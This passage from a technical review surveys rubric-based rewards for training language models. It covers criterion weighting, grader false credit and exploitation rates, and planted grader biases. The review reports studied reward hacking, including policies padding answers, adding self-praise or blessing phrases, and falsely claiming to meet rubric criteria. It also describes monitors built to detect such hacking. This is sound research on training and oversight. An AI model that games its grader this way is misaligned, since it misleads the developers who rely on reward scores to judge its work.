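Shen and colleagues reduce the weights of criteria whose verdicts tend to agree. They estimate the correlations from unlabelled responses, then apply "whitening", a transformation that removes correlations, and give equal weight to the transformed scores. If three criteria vary equally, and two have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is independent, their weights are 0.75, 0.75 and 1. Some double counting remains, because two exact copies of a criterion would get 0.71 each and together count 1.41 times as much as a single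 criterion.

With GPT-4o as the grader, whitened weights gave 73.3% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with 72.4% for weights that a language model assigned and 70.0% for equal weights. The lead over model-assigned weights is about three of JudgeBench's 350 pairs. A similar lead appeared on the much larger PPE set and with another grader, so it probably isn't due to chance.

Whitened weights don't reflect how important each criterion is. Shen and colleagues accept that model-assigned weights can work when one criterion clearly dominates and the model identifies it. Urgent care is arguably such a criterion in the nosebleed rubric. Scores on two criteria may also agree because good responses usually meet both, even though missing either would be serious.

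Another approach is to give each category of criteria a fixed share of the score. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) does this when grading financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria. Adding checks to a category splits its share more ways without enlarging it.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, balance categories of criteria during training. They sort the criteria for chat prompts into five categories, including factual reliability and communication style. Within each category, they normalise the responses' scores as GRPO does, then average the results with equal weights and normalise once more.

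Over the last third of training, the policy averaged 72.5 on Arena-Hard with this method and 67.4 with the ordinary sum. Averaging the categories' scores without normalising them gave 64.8. Xia and colleagues suggest that categories with widely spread scores then dominate the average. On medical prompts, where the rubrics were more balanced, the method gained 1.9 points.

Giving categories equal influence can be a mistake when some matter more than others. Suppose the nosebleed rubric has one category for the word limit and another for the remaining four criteria. The method then changes the advantages of responses A to D as follows.

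| Response | Ordinary sum | Balanced categories |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| B | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| C | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| D | −0.2 | +0.7 |

Training would now make D more likely, although D tells the family to stop warfarin, because it is short and brevity counts as much as everything else.

### Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani and colleagues drop the points altogether. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, treats a rubric like an exam and asks what level of quality best explains a response's pattern of verdicts. It borrows item response theory from educational testing, where each question has two properties. Difficulty is the level of quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. Discrimination is how sharply that chance rises with quality. The model is

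P(met) = Φ(discrimination × (quality − difficulty)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A criterion with high discrimination separates good responses from poor ones clearly. One with low discrimination says little about quality, whatever its weight in the original rubric.

Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1, and quality has a standard normal prior. A response that misses only the hardest criterion gets an estimated quality of 0.34, while one that misses only the easiest gets 0.25, because good responses rarely fail easy criteria. Both responses would get the same score if every criterion were worth equal points.

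A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and criterion, and training updates it as the policy changes. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method raised the average share of criteria met across four datasets by 1.7 points over ordinary weighted sums. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. The researchers trained each policy only once per condition, so the gain might not appear in a repeat run.

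The estimates also show which criteria are worth grading. When the method chose half the criteria to grade for each prompt, the policy did about as well as one trained on a weighted sum of the full list. On medical and scientific prompts, this shortened each training step by about a quarter.

The model assumes that the criteria all measure the same underlying quality, so better responses are more likely to meet each one. A word limit may violate this assumption, since responses with more useful advice tend to be longer. The method may also give a fault little influence, however dangerous it is. For example, if even good responses sometimes tell patients to stop a drug, that fault is a weak indicator of general quality.

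### How much precise weights matter

Psychologists studied a similar question decades ago, when they combined several measurements to predict outcomes such as students' grades. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even crude weights, such as equal ones, predict well and beat expert intuition. Wainer had earlier concluded that equal weights were not much worse than weights fitted by regression, and were often better.

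The reason is partly arithmetic. If the five nosebleed verdicts vary equally and independently, the weighted total has a correlation of 0.88 with a simple count of good verdicts. If each pair of verdicts has a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between the two scores rises to 0.96. Over many responses, they would produce similar rankings.

They can still differ on the responses that matter most. With equal weights, A, B and D all score four out of five, so the count can't separate the best response from one that omits urgent care or one that tells the family to stop an essential drug.

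Fine adjustments to the weights also seem to matter little in rubric rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the HealthBench score was 38.8% without importance labels and 37.2% with them, and changing the weights did not help in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* found that a benchmark's official weights improved on equal weights in only four of ten comparisons. But that test favours equal weights because it defines the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response meets.

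Precise weights would be hard to set anyway. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared experts' weights with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The average rank correlation was only 0.195, and in 10 of 48 rubrics it was negative, meaning the experts tended to give more weight to criteria the panel considered less necessary.

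Dawes's conclusion may not fully apply to training. Past students' measurements stay the same whatever weights are chosen, but a policy learns to change its responses to score well under the weights. If offering reassurance earns points more easily than judging urgency correctly, the policy can learn to reassure without judging urgency correctly, and the correlation that made equal weights safe disappears. In OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, hand-set weights generally made the policy refuse more harmless requests than fitted weights did, which shows that the choice of weights can affect the result.

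## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric

A grader's accuracy depends partly on the responses it grades. Suppose 5% of an untrained policy's answers about the father's nosebleed say only that "some nosebleeds need medical attention", and the grader always accepts this as telling the family to seek urgent care. If it judges every other answer correctly, it is 95% accurate on this criterion. In training, the vague sentence earns the same ten points as clear advice to seek urgent care, so GRPO makes it more likely whenever other answers in the group miss the criterion. If 60% of answers eventually say only this, the same grader is 40% accurate.

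A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is a poor guide to its accuracy on the responses the policy learns to write. False credit contributes more to this problem than wrongly refused credit, because the policy gains nothing by writing more of the answers that the grader underrates.

### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this effect in the four training runs that supplied their cases of false credit. All four runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. Two runs used 12,519 medical prompts and two used 19,806 science prompts, with model-written rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection. The two runs in each subject differed only in the grader.

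Before training, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of the panel of three frontier models on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with it on 92.1% of verdicts in each subject. The reward did not use the panel's verdicts.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked for newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training grader now marked "met" but had marked "not met" at the previous check. They then calculated

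exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

Suppose the grader newly credits an answer about the nosebleed with recommending urgent care (10 points), mentioning warfarin's effect (3) and keeping to the word limit (2). If the whole panel rejects only the credit for urgent care, the exploitation rate is 10/15, or 67%.

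| Subject | Training grader | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. In medical runs with the weak grader and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

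The starting rate in medicine is close to GPT-4o-mini's ordinary error rate, since roughly a third of the credit it gave the untrained policy was false by the panel's majority vote. The rate rose during training, but it can rise without false credit accumulating faster. Suppose a policy gains 60 genuine credits and 40 false ones between two early checks, then 20 genuine and 40 false between two later checks. The exploitation rate climbs from 40% to 67% only because genuine gains slowed as the policy ran out of easy improvements.

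In the medical run with the weak grader, the policy's panel score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while its score from the training grader kept rising. Its HealthBench score followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then falling to 0.277 at step 450. The policy lost about a fifth of its HealthBench gain over those last 250 steps, but it still scored higher than before training. The policy trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316 on HealthBench.

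### The self-internalisation gap

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three frontier models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalisation gap, a signal that takes less compute because it uses only the policy's own probabilities.

1. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses to each of 300 questions.
2. For each response, they calculate the average log-probability that the policy assigns to its tokens, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without.
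3. They subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average the differences over all the responses.

If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the log-probability gap is log(0.40) − log(0.50), or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.47, the gap narrows to −0.06. A gap near zero means the policy writes much the same answers with or without the rubric.

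Answers written with the rubric in view make a good target. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, more than twice what it gave the policy's ordinary answers. In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it wasn't useful for deciding when to stop.

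Stopping at the right time made only a modest difference. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, choosing the checkpoint with the training grader's highest score lost 0.45 to 1.81 points of panel score out of 100, while choosing by the gap lost at most 0.13.

The gap also can't be used to detect faults that the rubric doesn't mention, because it measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing until the end, although the final policy had become worse in ways the rubric hardly covered.

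### Accurate grading of an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues compared that final policy with the untrained model on 500 questions. The same panel of models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

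| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy did satisfy more of the rubric, but its answers got worse in other respects. Misapplied criteria can't explain this reversal, because the same strong models gave both judgements.

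The instructions may partly explain the size of the reversal, however. The panel models had no question-specific rubric, but they rated each of the five qualities before giving an overall score. They also had to score a response that listed many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. A judge without that instruction might have been more forgiving of long answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics put too much weight on inclusion. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that reward avoiding something, such as a false statement, carried only 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good medical answer contains than to list all the ways an answer could mislead someone.

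During training, the policy's success on the inclusion criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. When they compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with meeting the inclusion criteria (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to have come mainly from making more claims rather than less reliable ones.

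They also found a smaller decline on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. They consider this consistent with HealthBench's better balance, since 22.5% of its weight rewards avoidance. But that balance doesn't explain the ratings, because the policy had learned from the same inclusion-heavy rubrics and the judges never saw HealthBench's criteria. The difference more likely comes from the questions. To show that the imbalance causes the decline, researchers would have to change the balance and train again.

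### Missing criteria or faulty addition

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal but attributes it to the weighted sum. The researchers scored Qwen3-4B's medical answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The first set is specific to each conversation and resembles the rubrics used in training. The second contains criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on a weighted sum raised the score on the first set from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered the score on the second from 54.1 to 26.0.

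In a set of retrained models, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 23.8, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps, when it reached 35.9. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long text.

Length alone doesn't explain the fall in the score. Halving the maximum length in training made answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria was still only 27.1. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored the score only by preventing the policy from learning much.

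Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so missing criteria are unlikely to explain that third. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could still account for much of the other two-thirds, and some of the paper's own evidence supports it. When the researchers added an unnecessary high-risk test to the untrained model's answers, the weighted-sum reward hardly changed, because no criterion forbade it. The two explanations are compatible, and both describe faults that reward a policy for adding material.

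On comparable measures, training on a weighted sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. Judges without a rubric disagreed about whether there was a decline in science, where GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 1.2%. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 93.6% and 65.7% of pairs respectively.

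Training against a rubric doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a small training run on instruction-following prompts in which the average response shrank by a third while the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The 0.795 score came from the training grader at the best of ten checkpoints. When a second model graded newly written responses, the improvement was 0.023 and statistically inconclusive.

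### Graders with planted biases

In ordinary training runs, researchers can't observe true quality or isolate one grader bias from another. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both problems by planting a known bias. In their test environment, CHERRL, one grader scores the response against the rubric and a second checks for an irrelevant feature. The reward is

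reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The policy learns from the total, while the researchers track the rubric score separately. This score isn't true quality, since the first grader has biases of its own, but any gap between it and the reward must come from the planted feature.

The researchers planted four preferences, for specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each preference on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. They defined its start as the step at which the gap was large and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. To set this step, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds for "large" and "common" and took the most frequent result.

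| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good responses. Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that when good answers already tend to contain a feature, rewarding those answers also reinforces the feature, so the policy produces it more often and collects the bonus sooner. If so, reassurance would be a likely shortcut for medical answers, since good ones often contain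 it. But there were only six runs, and the policy might have found the shortcuts in the other two settings with longer training.

Once hacking began, the feature usually spread within about 100 steps. The format preference was the exception. Qwen3-4B could satisfy it only 66% of the time even when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The hacking also hurt performance on HealthBench. Training with an unbiased reward raised Qwen3-4B's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A bonus of half a point is large, and natural biases are probably weaker and less consistent. But the policy found the shortcuts in the same order when the researchers varied the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0.

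Something like the self-praise case also arises without being planted. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a policy increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric even when the derivation or explanation was missing, and the grader sometimes gave these responses high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers regraded such responses and required a quotation for each content criterion. They removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer.

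Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking without seeing the separate rubric score. The best version's estimate was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs, probably because self-praise or a blessing looks harmless until someone compares early responses with late ones. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

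### Stronger graders

A stronger grader is the most direct remedy for false credit, and it also limited the wider decline in quality. Judging overall quality without a rubric, GPT-5.4 rated the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as grader 2.26 points below the untrained model. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader, the gap was 0.95 points. In science, the gap was 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. Even the science policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, which had the smallest gap, won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

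Cost is the main obstacle. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so they can afford to use it for periodic checks but not for every response in training.

### Dropping random criteria

Yang and colleagues tried to make a weak grader harder to exploit. At each training step, their method removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria before calculating the reward. The grader scores all responses in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

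The method doesn't change which responses the reward favours on average, but it makes some advantages less reliable. Suppose response X leads its group by ten points on one criterion, while response Y leads by two points on each of five. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept, both have an average lead of five points, but the standard deviation is 5 for X and 2.2 for Y. Yang and colleagues argue that this noise slows learning that depends on a single criterion more than it slows broad improvement, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

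They trained policies of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score them every 20 steps on separate medical and science benchmarks. The table gives Claude's scores for the largest policy (8 billion parameters).

| Criteria dropped | Medical peak | Medical average, steps 400–600 | Science peak | Science average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
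| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

With the full rubric, the medical score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72. Late in training, the science answers all ran to the length limit, and responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall with reward models in 2023.

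Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, so stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have produced a better policy than continuing to train with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't tell where the peak is. The self-internalisation gap might locate the peak without much extra work, but nobody has reported combining it with dropout.

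Overlapping criteria weaken dropout, because when one is dropped, a duplicate can keep rewarding the same shortcut. If three criteria express one requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while dropping them as a block removes them 50% of the time. Block dropout gave better scores than independent dropout in both subjects and at every policy size.

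Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the responses in a group lowered the late medical score to 27.0, below the score with no intervention. One plausible reason is that these are often the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

### Protocol-level rubrics

The decline was also slower with ProRubric, the protocol-level rubric from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which groups the criteria by phase of the consultation. At step 50, the score on the physicians' criteria was 50.3 with ProRubric and 35.9 with the weighted sum. The final scores were 35.3 and 23.8. A larger, 8-billion-parameter policy also did better with ProRubric, scoring 45.8 compared with 29.5 with the weighted sum.

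Extra material could still increase the reward, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. The policy lost less because the material it added had more substance.

Fine-tuning the same model directly on example answers from the rubric dataset did better than any of these rewards, scoring 66.3 on the physicians' criteria. It also raised the ordinary HealthBench score about as much as ProRubric did. Performance fell elsewhere, including by 5.1 points on a set of difficult science questions, where ProRubric gained 2.8. Still, a developer who already has good example answers should try fine-tuning on them before assuming a rubric reward is needed.

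### Penalties for faults

If rubrics put too little weight on avoiding faults, the obvious remedy is to increase that weight. *Eat Your Precision* tested this by comparing several changes to the reward, using the same policy model and medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-5.4 was the final judge. In the table, the rubric score is the weighted share of criteria met, and the win rate is how often the judge, without a rubric, preferred the trained model's response to the untrained model's.

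| Reward | Rubric score | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on avoidance criteria | 36.4 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| New criteria added during training | 38.7 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Giving the avoidance criteria more weight barely helped, so weights alone can't explain the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The general criteria required every part of a response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They probably failed partly because a yes-or-no verdict treats one error and ten errors alike. If every long answer in a group fails a criterion, they all get the same score on it, and GRPO has no difference between them to learn from.

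The grader may also miss the fault. On 100 synthetic conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash detected 70% of replies that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too long. A program that counts words would enforce a length limit far more reliably.

FORK, the paper's own method, judges each sentence separately. A sentence counts if it is factually correct and contributes enough towards the rubric's criteria. Several sentences on the same criterion have to share its credit, which discourages repetition. Precision is the share of sentences that count, and the reward is

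reward = 2 × precision × rubric score / (precision + rubric score).

An answer with a rubric score of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.32, while one with 0.5 on both gets 0.5. Every sentence of padding now lowers the reward. This was the only method in the table whose trained policy GPT-5.4 judged better than the untrained one.

That judgement favours FORK somewhat, because the judge's prompt, taken from Mahmoud and colleagues, stresses correctness and conciseness. FORK still won 84.8% of comparisons with a different prompt. A more serious limitation is that FORK relies on the rubric to decide which sentences are necessary. The nosebleed rubric doesn't mention keeping the father upright, so a sentence advising it could count as padding. FORK therefore reduces the reward for useless additions but may also discourage useful advice that the rubric's writer forgot.

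### Criteria updated during training

The results of revising a rubric during training depend heavily on the method. *Eat Your Precision* tested a method from Rezaei and colleagues that adds criteria after comparing pairs of responses. The model trained this way had the highest rubric score but lost nearly nine out of ten comparisons with the untrained model. It met more inclusion criteria than the model trained on the ordinary rubric, but no more avoidance criteria.

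*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's highest-scoring response to each prompt with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the response appears to exploit a criterion, a model rewrites that criterion or adds a new one with a veto. If not, the model turns the most important difference in quality into a sharper criterion.

For example, one user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the rubric required only "a script". The policy returned Python code. The reference answer made the misreading obvious, and the revised rubric required a broadcast script and ruled out computer programs.

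Li and colleagues tracked how often the policy's answers beat GPT-4.1's over 300 training steps. With a fixed rubric, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. With two general criteria against hacking, the decline began around step 220. CARE's win rate was still rising when training ended, at 47%. The veto contributed to this, since results were worse when a violation only lowered the average.

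The reference answers mattered more. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the model's decisions about hacking when it had a reference answer, and with 67.1% when it didn't. Without reference answers, a version of the method that only repaired exploited criteria did worse than the fixed rubric on two of three benchmarks. CARE therefore needs a model that can already answer the prompts well, which limits its use for training models to surpass the best ones available. Simply training on GPT-4.1's answers gave smaller gains, so CARE's benefit did not come from imitation alone.

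For some tasks, developers can add a check that doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. Chen and colleagues' StitchCUDA, a system for writing graphics-processor code, combines the rubric score with a reward based on running the code. Code that looks right to the grader but doesn't work earns no net reward. No program could run an equivalent test on medical advice during training.

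## Rubric rewards compared with holistic preference labels

Claims that rubrics beat holistic judgement rest on three comparisons, which papers often merge. The first is between a grader using a rubric and the same grader giving an overall score without one. The second is between a rubric reward and a reward model trained on preference labels. In the third, people read answers from the trained policies and choose the better one. A rubric may do better than the alternative in one comparison and worse in another. For example, a rubric that helps a small model grade answers about nosebleeds could still train a policy whose answers people dislike.

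### What an overall choice reveals

The theoretical case for criteria is that an overall choice mixes everything together, so the label doesn't show which quality decided it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* expresses this as a formula. When a judge compares two responses on all the criteria at once, the chance that the first one wins is

P(first wins) = σ(β(αΔ + Z)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the curve from the Bradley-Terry model. Δ is the first response's lead on the criterion of interest, and α is that criterion's share of the total weight. Z is the combined weighted lead on all the other criteria, and β sets how sharply choices respond to differences in quality. A judge who considers only the one criterion picks the first response with probability σ(βΔ).

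The paper then asks how much each kind of choice reveals about Δ. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity:

information from overall choice / information from single-criterion choice = α² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)),

where *p* is the first response's chance of winning overall and *q* is its chance on the one criterion.

Suppose five criteria have equal weight, β is 1, and one nosebleed response leads by 2 on urgent care. A judge who looks only at urgency picks that response 88% of the time. If the other response's advantages make Z equal to −0.4, they cancel the lead and the overall choice is 50/50. The overall choice then carries about a tenth as much information about urgency as the single-criterion choice. If both choices were close to even, it would carry a twenty-fifth as much. These figures overstate the information in the overall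 choice, because the formula treats Z as known, whereas the label used to train a model records only which response won.

The argument is weaker when the goal is to learn which response is better overall. Under the same assumptions, with equal weights and close contests, one choice on each of five criteria determines the weighted total just as precisely as five independent overall choices. So splitting the judgement shows which criteria the responses differ on, but it gives no more information about the total for the same number of judgements.

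The formula also assumes that the rubric covers everything the judge cares about. A real labeller may respond to qualities that nobody wrote down, and an overall label can reflect them. A rubric can list nearly everything that matters about a drug dose, but Spangher and colleagues found that even a long one misses much of what readers like in short stories.

### The same grader with and without a rubric

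The main result of *Rubrics as Rewards* compares two policies trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The grader gave each response an overall rating, using a rubric for one policy and no guidance for the other. The rubric raised the final score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

Both gains are relative, so they look larger than they would in percentage points. In an earlier version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 28% relative gain on HealthBench was a rise from 24.9% to 31.9%.

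The HealthBench gain is also less independent of the training setup than the GPQA-Diamond gain. HealthBench is a set of rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded responses in both training and the final test. A policy that had learned to satisfy GPT-4o-mini's rubric grading was therefore tested in much the same way as it was trained. GPQA-Diamond uses answer keys instead of rubrics, so its smaller gain is better evidence that the policy learned something beyond the format of the test.

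Much of the rubrics' advantage may come from the reference answers used to write them. In the training runs on HealthBench prompts, a grader given the reference answer but no rubric produced about two-thirds of the rubrics' gain over direct ratings.

Information from a better source can't explain the whole advantage of rubrics, though. When Qwen-7B-Instruct, a small model, wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the trained policy still reached 31.9%, eight points above the policy trained on direct ratings. A plain list of things to look for seems to help a grader even when a non-expert wrote it. The gain may instead arise because training with any checklist leads a policy to include more items, which raises its score on HealthBench's checklists.

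Rubrics helped the smallest grader most. The table gives the HealthBench scores of policies trained on synthetic medical rubrics with different graders.

| Grader used in training | Direct rating | Rating with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |

The 14-billion-parameter grader gained almost nothing, so the benefit doesn't shrink steadily with size. A separate test without training gave a more regular pattern. In that test, o3 made a worse version of each of about 3,000 clinician-approved answers, for instance by removing a warning or a dose. Graders of every size picked out the original more often with a rubric, and the smaller ones improved most. The task suits a rubric well, because a checklist can catch a missing warning.

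A direct rating has known weaknesses that a rubric might reduce. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists several biases of model judges, including a preference for longer answers and for their own writing. But a bad rubric can be worse than none, as Shen and colleagues found with rubrics written from the prompt alone.

### A rubric against a trained reward model

A grader's direct rating is a weak stand-in for preference labels because the grader hasn't been trained on any choices between responses. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison on medical prompts. For the preference reward, GPT-4.1 labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained a reward model on the labels. For the rubric reward, GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini applied them. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each reward, and GPT-4.1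 compared the answers of each resulting policy with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the starting model.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, pairs written by the policy | 26.8% | 30.4 |
| Reward model, pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 28.0 |
| Reward model, both kinds of pair | 30.7% | 30.3 |
| Rubric, first draft | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of strong responses | 26.5% | 31.6 |
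| Rubric refined with four varied pairs | 34.4% | 35.1 |

The first-draft rubric had a lower win rate than the reward model and roughly the same score on HealthBench. Only the refined rubrics did clearly better than the reward model, so the result supports using good rubrics, not just any rubric.

The comparison still doesn't control for several differences. The most refined rubrics drew on responses from 16 leading models, which weren't in the reward model's training data. The reward model was built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which probably understands text less well than GPT-4.1-mini. It was also trained on at most about 10,000 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have trained successful reward models on as many as 20 million samples. They argue that specialised fields such as medicine rarely have so much data. All the preference labels came from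 GPT-4.1, so the experiment doesn't show how rubrics compare with labels from people.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) makes the broader claim in its title. The paper studies instruction-following and uses weighted averages of continuous checklist scores to guide preference tuning. It therefore tests a different way of producing preferences more than a replacement for them.

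### Why the best responses matter most

Zhang and colleagues refined their rubrics on strong responses for a mathematical reason. If training balances reward against staying close to the starting model, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / t),

where a smaller *t* lets the policy move further. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *t* is 0.1. The top tenth of responses then makes up 63% of what the trained policy writes, while the bottom half makes up less than 1%. Mistakes in ranking poor answers hardly matter, because the policy soon stops writing them. Mistakes at the top determine what it writes instead.

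In these calculations, a reward that ranked only the best 10% of responses correctly produced close to the best achievable win rate once training had moved the policy a moderate distance from its starting point. With a reward that reversed the order of the best responses, the win rate could look fine early in training and then collapse.

Rubrics have particular trouble separating very good answers, which often meet the same criteria. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a clot in a vein behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned, and one for other nerves that might be affected. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

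Refining the rubrics made them only somewhat more accurate. On pairs from the stronger model, the first-draft rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's choice 40.3% of the time and the most refined ones 47.9%, with ties counted as errors. On pairs from the weaker model, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. A reward model returns a continuous score and almost never ties, which is an advantage here if small differences in its scores are meaningful. Accuracy on the stronger model's pairs also does not fully predict how well the trained policy performs. Rubrics refined with four pairs from a single strong model were slightly more accurate on the stronger model's pairs (49.2%) but trained a policy with a lower win rate (31.4%).

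### Ratings and preferences from the same annotators

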